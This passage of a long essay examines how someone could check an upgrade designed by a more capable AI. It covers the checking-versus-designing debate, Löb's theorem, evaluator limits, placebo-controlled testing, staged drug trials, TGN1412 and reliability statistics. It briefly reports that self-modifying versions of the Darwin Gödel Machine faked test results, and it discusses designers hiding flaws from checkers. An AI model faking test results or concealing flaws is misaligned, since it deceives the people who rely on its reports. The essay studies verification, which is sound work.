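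John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, sides with Yudkowsky on this point. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that most of his disagreements with Christiano come from Christiano's view that solutions are generally easy to check. Wentworth thinks the hard part of most fields is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, and that people without expertise lack this knowledge whether they are designing a solution or checking one. A layperson who hires a hacker can see whether the hack works, but wouldn't think to ask whether anyone else will be able to modify the code. He also argues that if checking were easy, people would already have found and fixed many more of the flaws in everyday products.

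Christiano objected that this answered a different claim. He says that checking is easier than designing, which can be true even where checking is hard. A refrigerator may well have flaws its buyers never notice, but he thinks this matters little unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

This is a fair reply, but it does little to help the user of the memory implant, who was never going to design one. The user has to accept or refuse the upgrade, and that choice requires checking that is good enough in absolute terms. Even if Christiano is right about nearly every field, the user may still be unable to tell a good setting from a harmful one.

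Wentworth also draws an argument from computer science. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. A programmer can keep to simple cases, but a checker has to handle whatever program is submitted, and a dishonest programmer may submit the hardest one they can find.

If Christiano is given a program and cannot tell whether it stops, his answer is to send it back and ask for one where he can tell. A user could likewise refuse every setting that does not come with an easy check. As with Conitzer's ants, this policy means going without good things that are hard to check, but a healthy person can do without an optional upgrade.

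The policy does not protect against a design that looks fine but is flawed. Christiano relies on someone else to point out such flaws. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one that another person or an AI system has found is usually easy. The AI researcher Jan Leike makes the same case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* and proposes having one language model look for bugs in code that another has written. Christiano asked his critics for an example of a flaw that people could not recognize even after someone showed it to them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that they are rare.

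Other participants in the debate objected that finding flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. One cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found a mistake. The example partly supports each side. Other mathematicians could see the mistake once someone pointed it out, but it had gone unnoticed all that time even though the proof was short, the specification was exact, the readers were experts, and Kempe was not trying to hide it.

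Sending designs back also carries a statistical risk, because an unsound one may eventually pass. Suppose that one in ten of the designer's settings is sound, and that the user accepts every sound one and rejects 95% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 settings, the user would accept 100 sound ones and 45 unsound ones, so about 31% of the accepted settings would be unsound. If only one in a hundred were sound, that share would be about 83%. A user who keeps refusing until something passes is safe only if the checks are extremely good or the designer's settings are mostly sound. The risk grows if the designer learns from each refusal what the user can notice.

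Christiano's case seems strong for honest errors. An honest designer doesn't try to hide its mistakes, so outside critics have a good chance of finding them. Wentworth's case is stronger for flaws the designer conceals, except where a test like Freivalds' can catch a flaw wherever it is. The word test comes fairly close to doing this for the promised ability, but nobody has found a similar test for the user's values.

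### Proving that a stronger mind is sound

Logic limits how far anyone can prove, once and for all, that the designer reasons soundly or that the user still will after the upgrade. Such a proof would save a great deal of checking.

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system containing ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that 1 equals 2. If the system could prove that conditional, it could also prove that 1 equals 2. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

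Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, work out what this means for an imaginary agent that acts only on proofs. The agent wants to build a successor that reasons by the same rules and acts whenever it can prove an action safe. To approve the successor without examining each of its future actions, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions it has already proved safe itself, so it gains nothing from the successor's reasoning. It can approve a successor with weaker rules, because a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one sound. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so each generation is less capable than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but described the underlying puzzle as only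 partly solved and the problem for agents that reason with probabilities as open.

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares add that an agent cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. It has to conclude from general reasoning that the successor's actions will be good, whatever they turn out to be. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents would ever rely entirely on proofs, but consider proof the best available model of this kind of reasoning.

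A person considering the memory implant is in a similar position, since they cannot list the thoughts they would have with eight items in mind. But Löb's theorem is a smaller obstacle for them than for the imaginary agent, because people do not act only on proofs. Nobody has proved that their own mind is sound, yet most people have good reason to trust it about where they left their keys. The theorem rules out a complete guarantee that a mind could give itself, but people can still use ordinary evidence about how well the mind works, before or after the upgrade.

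Self-improving software has also moved from proof to evidence in recent years. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program called the Gödel machine. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its goal. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve the goal better than continuing to search. The machine does not escape Löb's theorem, because it takes its axioms for granted. In practice, proving that a change will be useful also requires axioms that describe the situations the machine will face, and nobody can supply these for most real tasks.

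*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement for a proof and relies on tests. It describes a programming assistant that edits its own code, tries each new version on a set of programming tasks, and adds working versions to an archive from which later ones can be built. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model did not change. The system had improved the code around it, for example by adding better tools for editing files.

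These are large gains, and a demand for proof would probably have blocked every one of them. But the scores cover only the tasks the researchers chose, and they also caught some versions faking test results. Testing was a reasonable substitute for proof partly because failures did little harm. The researchers could stop using a bad version and go back to an earlier one in the archive. A person who tries a bad setting for the memory implant has no earlier copy of their brain to restore.

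### What no trusted evaluator can do

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that any evaluator that never makes a mistake must leave some surprisingly easy questions unanswered. This limit would apply to any such evaluator used by someone who cannot check the implant alone.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under strict definitions of these terms. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

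The simplest version of the argument concerns an AI system, A, that judges whether programs always stop. Someone writes this short program, G, which contains a copy of its own text:

```
program G:
    if A judges that G always stops:
        run forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A judged that G always stops, G would run forever and A would be wrong. So if A is accurate, it never gives this verdict, and G takes the other branch and stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore conclude that G stops, but A cannot give that answer without making it false.

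Developers could build an improved system that handles G, but someone could then write a new version of G about the improved system. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that use randomness, and to many other properties of programs, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. Even if a system only has to estimate probabilities to within 0.25, it must still abstain on some program that stops at least 99% of the time.

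For a single upgrade, the theorem implies very little. Panigrahy and Sharan say that it concerns the worst case, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Under their definition, a system falls short of human-level reasoning if it fails on even one contrived program. The user of the memory implant needs a correct verdict on only one device, and if the evaluator answers "don't know", they can decline the upgrade and be no worse off than before.

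G also causes trouble only because it consults A and then does the opposite of what A predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs which consult the system judging them may become plausible as AI systems grow more general. An implant could do this if it sent its computations to the same AI system that had evaluated it. The user can insist on a device with no connection to its evaluator.

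Limiting computation also helps. Panigrahy and Sharan show that an accurate system may need nearly as many steps to determine whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps as that number itself. This would be a serious obstacle if the number were extremely large. But if the designer limits the memory implant to a million steps per pulse, an evaluator can run all of them for any brain recording the user supplies and see exactly which pulse the device would deliver.

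## Measuring whether a mind has improved

The user of the memory implant could score higher on a word test for many reasons besides a better memory. Research on brain-training games and stimulant drugs shows how easily people mistake a higher score for real improvement.

### Ruling out other reasons for a higher score

Suppose the user recalls four words before the new setting is switched on and six words a month later. The gain means little unless the starting score, or baseline, was typical of that person. People remember less after sleeping badly, and they are most likely to seek a memory upgrade when their memory is worse than usual, which might have improved anyway. Testing several times over two weeks gives a fairer baseline than testing on a single afternoon, but it has to be done before the change.

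Practice raises scores too. Someone who takes a word test every day may learn to link the words into a story, and can then recall more of them without holding more separate items in mind. Using fresh words each time does not remove this advantage. The user can practice until the score stops rising and then take the baseline. A control group of people who take the same tests on the same schedule without the new setting gives a further check. If the control group's average rises from 4 words to 5.2 while the user's score rises from 4 to 6, practice probably accounts for 1.2 of the extra words and the setting for the other 0.8.

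The right way to test whether training worked is to compare the gains of the trained and untrained groups. Testing each group's gain separately can mislead. In *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects*, trained children raised their average on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test made of visual patterns, from 35.2 to 36.9. The rise was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The untrained children went from 27.5 to 28, which was not significant. These results don't show that the training worked, because chance could easily explain the difference between gains of 1.7 and 0.5 points. The trained children had also started more than seven points ahead. Assigning people to groups at random makes such a head start unlikely, at least when the groups are large.

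Because a helper can switch the implant's setting on and off, the user can also serve as their own control. The helper picks five days out of ten at random, turns the new setting on for those days, and doesn't tell the user which they are. There are 252 ways to choose the five days, so if the setting does nothing, the chance that the user's five best scores all fall on those days is 1 in 252. This works only if the effect comes and goes within a day, and it may not if the brain adapts to the device.

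### Feeling sharper

The helper keeps the days secret because expecting to improve may be enough to raise a score. Foroughi, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Placebo effects in cognitive training*, recruited people with two different flyers, only one of which promised brain training and cognitive enhancement. Everyone took two tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to reason without relying on acquired knowledge), trained for one hour, and took two more tests the next day. The staff they met did not know the experiment's purpose or which flyer each person had answered. Those who had answered the flyer promising enhancement gained five to ten IQ points, according to the New Statesman (2016), and the others did not improve.

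Both groups did the same hour of training, so the training cannot explain why only one gained. Expectation might, but the participants had chosen which flyer to answer, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried on the second day. A later study that used the same procedure, *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, found no gain on Raven's matrices. Foroughi said that his results did not invalidate earlier work on brain training, according to George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects*. Expectation might also explain a rise from four items to five with the memory implant, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a rise from four to eight.

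Expectation changes people's opinion of their performance more reliably than it changes the performance itself. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes an experiment in which researchers told people that a certain tone would help or harm their thinking. The expectation strongly affected how well people thought they had done but had no effect on their actual performance. The evidence is mixed, though. In another experiment, sham brain stimulation improved people's scores without changing how well they thought they had done.

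Drugs can produce the same false impression. In *Enhancement stimulants*, Ilieva and Farah (2013) describe their own double-blind trial of the amphetamine Adderall in healthy people, in which neither the participants nor the staff knew who had received the drug and who a placebo. The trial was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but found none on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and mental control. The participants still tended to believe that they had done better on the drug. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (Batistela, Bueno and colleagues, 2016), 36 students and graduates received either a placebo or one of three doses of methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin. The groups' scores on attention and memory tests did not differ, but people on the highest dose reported feeling better than those on the placebo.

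People on stimulants may mistake energy or a good mood for clear thinking. If the memory implant's stimulation also lifts the user's mood, the user may sincerely report a better memory when no test can detect an improvement. Self-report is therefore weak evidence for the promised ability. It is more useful for detecting side effects, because only the user can report a headache or constant unease. A good mood could hide some side effects too.

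Keeping the user blind to the setting may be difficult. Someone whose memory had doubled would notice within minutes, but this does no harm, because the promised effect is what gave the setting away. A buzzing sensation is a bigger problem, because it reveals that the setting is on whether or not the user's memory has improved. The remedy is a dummy setting that buzzes in the same way. Brain-training researchers do something similar when they give the control group a different kind of training. *Transfer of training from one working memory task to another* did not tell any of its 43 volunteers that there were two kinds of training.

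Researchers can also ask people what they expect. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of research on healthy older adults, found only four studies that had done so. In one, people expected more from the control group's puzzle games than from the training, yet the trained group improved more on a test of memory for positions. Expectations would have favored the control group, so the gain was probably real. Each evening, before seeing the score, the memory implant's user could write down whether they thought the setting had been on and how well they thought they had done.

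### Harder work and worse results

A real gain on one test may not transfer to anything else. In *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training*, Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) write that mental training usually fails to improve untrained abilities or everyday functioning. But the memory implant isn't training, and a real increase in capacity might transfer more widely than a practiced skill. To find out, the user needs tasks that look nothing like a word test, such as following an eight-step argument or comparing two apartments on four features.

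Such tasks can reveal a drawback that simpler tests miss. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 the knapsack problem, a puzzle in which they had to choose the most valuable combination of items that stayed under a weight limit. The items differed in weight and value, and each added item doubled the number of possible combinations. At four visits, at least a week apart, participants received methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, the wakefulness drug modafinil or a placebo, in random order and double-blind. They attempted eight puzzles twice at each visit, with up to four minutes per attempt.

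The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle and moved about six more items in or out of the knapsack. They found the best combination about as often as on the placebo, but the average value of their knapsacks was slightly lower, and each move added less value. Their first full knapsack had fewer items in common with the best one. Bowman and colleagues conclude that people on the drugs were more persistent and less systematic.

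People who gained more than average from each move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and the reverse was true of those who gained less than average on the placebo. The averages did not show this pattern. A user who already thinks well should therefore ask how an upgrade affects people like them, because it could harm them even if it helps most users.

The participants had also taken standard tests of reaction time, planning and memory. Neither their scores on these tests nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how a drug would affect someone's performance on the knapsack problem. So even if the memory implant produced good results on simple tests for a long time, its effect on difficult decisions could remain unknown. The experiment used only single doses, so it cannot show what months of use would do. But it does undermine claims, based only on simple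 tests, that an upgrade has no important downside.

Brain stimulation may also improve one ability at the expense of a closely related one. In an experiment that Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh published in 2013, people learned numerical material while a weak current passed through their scalps. According to the review *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, stimulation over the parietal cortex, toward the back of the head, made people learn faster but use what they had learned less automatically. Stimulation over the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, had the opposite effects. Researchers who measured only learning speed would have called the parietal stimulation a success.

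*Can transcranial electrical stimulation improve learning difficulties in atypical brain development?* reports that the experiment had only 19 participants, aged 20 to 31, and three conditions, one of them a sham. Nineteen people are too few to show how large losses in other abilities usually are, and some enhancers may cause none. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* describes a small trial of caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil. Methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning, caffeine improved sustained attention, and the researchers found no losses in the other abilities they tested.

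Testing more abilities would catch more losses, but it would also raise more false alarms. If a setting affects none of 20 abilities, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a loss, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The user can repeat any test that shows a loss, since a false alarm will probably not appear twice.

### Why evolution did not already do it

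An evolutionary argument may help the user decide which drawbacks to test for. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose asking why, if an enhancement is so good, people have not already evolved it. Natural selection has had a very long time to work on the human brain, so an improvement with no apparent drawbacks deserves suspicion. They describe three kinds of answer that could remove this suspicion, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) restates them with some updates.

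One possible answer is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. If people can hold only four items in mind because a larger store would burn too many calories, the memory implant passes easily, since most of its likely buyers can afford more food. People also face different demands now. A hunter-gatherer had to notice a predator at the edge of vision, while an office worker has to concentrate on a spreadsheet. An implant that improved concentration by making its user a little less aware of their surroundings might be useful at a desk but dangerous on a bicycle.

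Bostrom and Sandberg do not approve every enhancement on these grounds. Modafinil lets people sleep less, which is a concern because sleep does more than save energy, and scientists understand its other functions poorly. The four-item limit on working memory may also serve a purpose, such as keeping old thoughts from interfering with new ones.

Another answer is that evolution was unable to make the change. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this holds only if evolution could not have produced the same ability by any means. The memory implant doesn't pass just because no animal could grow a silicon chip, since more brain tissue or different wiring might have been enough. Evolution can also get stuck when every small step toward an improvement makes things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people still have an appendix for this reason, since a smaller one is more prone to dangerous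 infection. Or there may not have been enough time. They calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% can take 9,200 generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population, which is about 230,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

The remaining answer is that people want something evolution did not favor, such as contraception. This answer does little to justify the memory implant, because a better memory would presumably have helped people survive and raise children too. When evolution would also have favored what people want and no other answer applies, Bostrom and colleagues suspect a large hidden drawback.

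The memory implant's result depends on why the limit of four exists, which the designer has not been able to explain. The user should treat the question as open and test for harm where it is likely, including in awareness of surroundings, sleep, and the ability to let go of old thoughts.

The main objection to the test is that evolution is not a wise engineer. The limit may serve no purpose and simply result from how nerve cells happen to be connected, in which case there is no hidden benefit to lose. Bostrom and colleagues agree that evolution isn't wise, but they compare it to an engineer because people can hope to improve on evolution where the comparison fails. This seems a good reply, but it also makes the test easy to pass, since somebody can invent a plausible evolutionary story for almost any enhancement, and an AI designer could invent dozens. The test is therefore better for raising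 suspicions than for dismissing them. Even a sound answer would show only that there is no general reason to keep the limit of four, and the device could still do harm in some other way.

### Claims that take decades to check

If the designer also promised that the implant would protect its user from dementia, or do no harm over a lifetime, no test before the operation could confirm it. The ACTIVE trial of mental training for older adults shows how long such evidence can take and how uncertain it can remain. In 1998 and 1999, researchers recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over and randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group that received no training. Speed training was a computer task in which people had to take in increasingly complex displays in less and less time. The researchers randomly assigned some of those who completed at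 least eight of the ten sessions to receive booster sessions about one and three years later.

*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) matched 2,021 of the participants with their medical insurance claims through 2019. It reports hazard ratios, which compare how fast two groups receive a diagnosis. A ratio of 0.75 means a rate 25% lower than in the control group, and a range that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference.

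| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 239 of 491 (49%) | |
| All speed training | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Speed training with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed training without boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

None of the three kinds of training had a significant effect overall. Each kind was given with or without boosters, making six subgroups, and the encouraging result comes from one of them. If training did nothing and the six comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would be about 26%. The analysis plan the researchers registered in advance also left out the boosters. Coe and colleagues call this an oversight, because boosters had been part of the trial from the beginning. One of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the speed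 training.

The people who received boosters had also shown that they would finish a course, so they may have been healthier or more diligent than the average member of the control group. This does not easily explain the result, because people who finished the speed training but received no boosters did no better than the control group. The fairest comparison is between finishers who received boosters and finishers who did not, because the boosters were assigned at random. It gives a ratio of 0.81, with a range from 0.66 to 1.00, which is borderline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, Susan Kohlhaas of Alzheimer's Research UK called the study encouraging but said it does not show that brain training can prevent dementia. The statistician Baptiste Leurent did not consider one subgroup finding strong evidence.

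Early test scores were a poor guide to the long-term result. Immediately after training, 74% of the reasoning group had reliably improved at reasoning, and the group was still ahead ten years later, but its risk of dementia was not significantly lower. Almost 28 years passed between the first recruitment and the report. If evidence about the memory implant took that long, the device would be out of production before the user could read the results.

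Claims made by companies that sell embryo selection for intelligence also take many years to check. The service is not an upgrade in the sense used here, because it determines which child is born and does not change anyone's brain, but the buyer is in a similar position. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes Herasight, which screens embryos for traits including height, longevity and IQ. Such companies add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a score for each embryo.

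*A new polygenic score for intelligence*, by the advocate Kirkegaard, reports that Herasight's predictor explains 16% of the variation in general cognitive ability among participants in the UK Biobank, a large research database. The figure comes from the company's own study. Even if it is right, the prediction for any one person is very rough. IQ scores have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 15 points, and a predictor that explains 16% of the variation still has a typical error of 15 × √0.84, or 13.7 points.

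The likely gain from choosing among embryos is also modest. Predicted scores would have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.16, or 6 points, in the whole population. Siblings are genetically similar, so the figure within a family is roughly 6 ÷ √2, or 4.2 points. The highest of five random scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so parents who chose the highest-scoring of five embryos could expect about 5 extra points. This assumes that the predictor works as well among siblings as among strangers and that the chosen embryo leads to a birth. If the IQs of ordinary siblings correlate at about 0.5, the chosen child would still score lower than an unselected brother or sister about 37% of the time.

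A modest gain can sound much larger in a sales pitch. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a test that would triple a child's chance of admission to MIT. Under the same assumptions as before, choosing the best of five embryos would more than double the chance of an IQ above 145, but only from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 320.

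Independent geneticists are skeptical of this kind of screening. The American College of Medical Genetics and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine both say it is not ready for clinical use, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026). Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out that there is no definitive set of genetic markers for intelligence, only many variants with very slight associations. This is compatible with Herasight's figure, because many slight associations can add up to a weak prediction, which may be scientifically interesting but still a poor basis for choosing a child.

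The parents could hardly ever tell whether the company had been right. They would wait years for a meaningful IQ score, and they would never meet the child who would have grown from another embryo. A score ten points below the prediction would be well within the normal error. Researchers can check the predictor much sooner by applying it to adults who have already taken intelligence tests. The memory implant's user can't rely on a similar check, because nobody has yet lived with the new setting for 20 years.

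## Staged trials and what each stage can show

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. In 1949, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade gave lithium to patients with mania. He suspected that something in their bodies was poisoning them, a theory that had led him to inject guinea pigs with lithium salts. The theory was wrong, but several patients improved remarkably, and lithium is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. Researchers still disagree about how it works. They cannot fully explain general anesthesia either, although surgeons have used it since 1846.

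Doctors can use treatments they can't explain by measuring doses and effects. Anesthetists compare gases by the concentration at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon cuts. Psychiatrists measure lithium in the blood because the level that helps is close to the toxic level. Randomly assigning patients to receive a treatment or not, then comparing the results, doesn't require a theory of how the treatment works.

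Without an explanation, though, doctors have little basis for predicting what a treatment will do at a dose, in a kind of patient or over a period that nobody has tried. They learned that lithium can damage the thyroid and kidneys only through years of use. The user of the memory implant would face the same uncertainty with less reason to accept the risk, because a memory for four items is normal, whereas mania and surgery without anesthesia are terrible. Anesthesia also usually wears off the same day, so patients are exposed to it only briefly.

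### The usual stages

Medicine limits the harm from bad surprises by testing new treatments on a few people before many. The numbers below are typical of drug trials, and device trials are often smaller.

| Stage | Question | Who takes part | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Is it safe enough to try on a person, and at what dose? | Cells and animals | Serious harm near the intended human dose |
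| First humans (phase 1) | What does a low dose do to people? | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | A serious reaction |
| Dose-finding (phases 1 and 2) | Which dose helps without doing too much harm? | Up to several hundred patients | Too many bad reactions at one dose |
| Controlled comparison (phase 3) | Does it work better than a placebo or the usual treatment? | About 300 to 3,000 patients | More harm in the treated group, or results so clear that continuing would be wrong |
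| Surveillance after approval (phase 4) | What happens in ordinary use? | Everyone who receives it | A regulator restricts or withdraws it |

The early stages give only rough answers. In a common design for cancer drugs, doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a severe reaction, they move to a higher dose. If one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and move up only if none of those three reacts. Suppose the dose causes a severe reaction in one patient out of three. There is about a 30% chance, (2/3)³, that none of the first three reacts, and about a 13% chance that exactly one reacts and the next three don't. So the doctors have about a 43% chance of moving to a higher dose.

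### TGN1412

The early stages failed in London in March 2006, when a drug that monkeys had tolerated put six healthy men in intensive care. The German company TeGenero had developed the drug, an antibody called TGN1412, to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. The antibody attached to CD28, a molecule on the surface of immune cells called T cells. TeGenero expected it to multiply the T cells that restrain the immune system.

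*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys given up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four consecutive weeks showed no signs of illness. TeGenero set the first human dose at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times lower.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) gives the timetable. Parexel, the company running the trial, planned to infuse eight volunteers within two hours, six with TGN1412 and two with a placebo. It began at 8 a.m. on 13 March and gave the sixth infusion at 9. Symptoms started one to two hours after a man received the drug, so the first volunteer's reaction came too late to stop most of the other infusions. By midnight, all six who had received TGN1412 needed intensive care. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that they survived, but *Living in LALA land* reports that some had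 permanent injuries.

The volunteers' immune cells had released a flood of cytokines, chemical signals that cause inflammation. The people who approved the trial knew this could happen. In a letter on TeGenero's notepaper, an expert had told the ethics committee that the risk was low but could not be completely ruled out. The committee asked how Parexel had calculated the volunteers' payment, whether it would screen them for tuberculosis, and whether it could simplify the information sheet. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned giving the drug to so many people in one morning.

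Researchers took years to work out why the monkeys had shown so little sign of the danger. The regulator found that the drug was pure and correctly formulated. Some scientists then suspected a small difference between human and monkey CD28, but *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that later work found the two to be identical. A more likely explanation, which appeared in 2010, is that the damage in humans came from a kind of memory T cell that carries CD28 and can release large amounts of cytokines. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the corresponding monkey cells do not carry CD28, so the drug could not attach to them. This explanation may be incomplete, since *Living in LALA land* suggests that researchers have underestimated the role of another part of the antibody.

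TeGenero was right that its drug would fit the monkeys' CD28, but nobody knew at the time that monkeys and humans differed in which cells carried it. The company also had a much more detailed theory than Cade had for lithium. A theory can make people too confident that a result in one species will hold in another, and an AI designer could supply a very good theory. There were also some reasons for caution, since the treated monkeys had moderately raised cytokine levels, and CD28 is present on most T cells, which made it surprising that the drug would mainly affect the ones that restrain the immune system.

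The British government asked a group of experts led by Gordon Duff to investigate, and the group made 22 recommendations. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that one was to give the first dose in similar trials to a single person, then wait long enough for a reaction to develop before treating anyone else. The group also wanted regulators to consult outside experts on riskier drugs, and companies to use more kinds of evidence when calculating a dose, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. Regulators later published, and then updated, a guideline on reducing such risks.

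The Royal Statistical Society said trial plans should justify the interval between one volunteer and the next, define what would count as safe, and estimate in advance how many people would react badly at each dose. It also recommended tests on human cells, because scaling a dose from one species to another may not be good enough for biological drugs. All of these measures would suit the memory implant. Even if its designer can't be required to explain the setting, because no human could follow the explanation, it can be required to predict in numbers what will go wrong.

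Another of the Society's recommendations is harder to apply. It wanted to exclude healthy volunteers from high-risk trials, and to treat the first drug of a new class as high-risk. Under that rule, the first people to try the memory implant would have to be patients, although it is designed for healthy people. Results from someone with epilepsy may not carry over to a healthy brain, for the same kind of reason that results from monkeys did not carry over to the men in London.

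### What it means when nobody has been harmed

Even if no participant in a trial suffers serious harm, the true risk of such harm could still be above zero. A simple formula gives an estimate of how high it could be.

Let p be the chance that the upgrade seriously harms any one person, and suppose that n people try it independently. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a trial without harm would be surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at the value of p that would give only a 5% chance of seeing no harm:

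(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n people is seriously harmed, the 95% upper bound on the risk of serious harm is about 3/n (the rule of three).

| People without serious harm | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
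| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The rule gives too high a bound for very small groups but is accurate for groups of about 30 or more. A single case of harm raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 people.

The rule also assumes that researchers can tell that the upgrade caused the harm. This is easy if the implant causes a seizure as soon as it is switched on, but hard if it causes a problem that people without implants also have. Suppose 2% of people become depressed each year, and the memory implant raises this to 3%. Among 300 users, researchers would expect nine cases instead of six, and chance alone would produce nine or more about 15% of the time. Among 3,000 users, they would expect 90 cases instead of 60, and chance alone would hardly ever produce that many. They would still need a control group to know that 60 cases would be normal without the implant.

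### Why testing cannot show that failures are extremely rare

For some machines, a risk of one in a thousand is far too high. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered the software that keeps an aircraft flying. Engineers want such software to fail less than about once in a billion hours. To support that claim by the rule of three, testers would need to run it for three billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one copy would take more than 340,000 years, and a thousand copies would take more than 340 years.

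Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts. Testers can find a fault, fix it, and project future reliability from how quickly failures become rarer, but they have to extrapolate far beyond anything they have observed. Another approach is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a thousand runs and the failures were independent, three would fail together once in a billion runs. But different teams may make the same mistake, and showing that they do so rarely enough would take as much testing as before.

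The same arithmetic applies to the memory implant's software. If 300 people use it for 16 waking hours a day, they accumulate 4,800 hours daily. About 21 months without a dangerous failure could support a claim of less than one such failure per million hours. Supporting a claim of less than one per billion hours would take about 1,700 years without a failure. With a million users, one dangerous failure per million hours would mean 16 a day.

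A person can reasonably accept much less assurance than an airline needs. Patients accept operations with a 1% risk of a serious complication when they expect a large enough benefit. A limited trial may likewise be enough for a person who understands how large the remaining risk could be. Engineers can also guard against the most dangerous failures, such as the device delivering too much current, by proving that it stays within a safe limit or by adding a simple fuse, which is much easier to verify than the software.

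### Slow harms, rare harms and harms that need a crowd

A trial can only find harms that appear while it lasts. In the 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health tested fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. According to Attarwala, animals had tolerated a hundred times the human dose. In a pilot study, 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks, and the first examinations found no liver damage. Taken at face value, that result puts the risk below about 7% by the rule of three.

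In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped giving fialuridine to everybody, but seven others still became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they had liver transplants. The drug had been building up in the patients' DNA and damaging their mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. When researchers later gave it to woodchucks infected with a similar virus, the animals seemed to do well for eight weeks and began losing weight in the twelfth.

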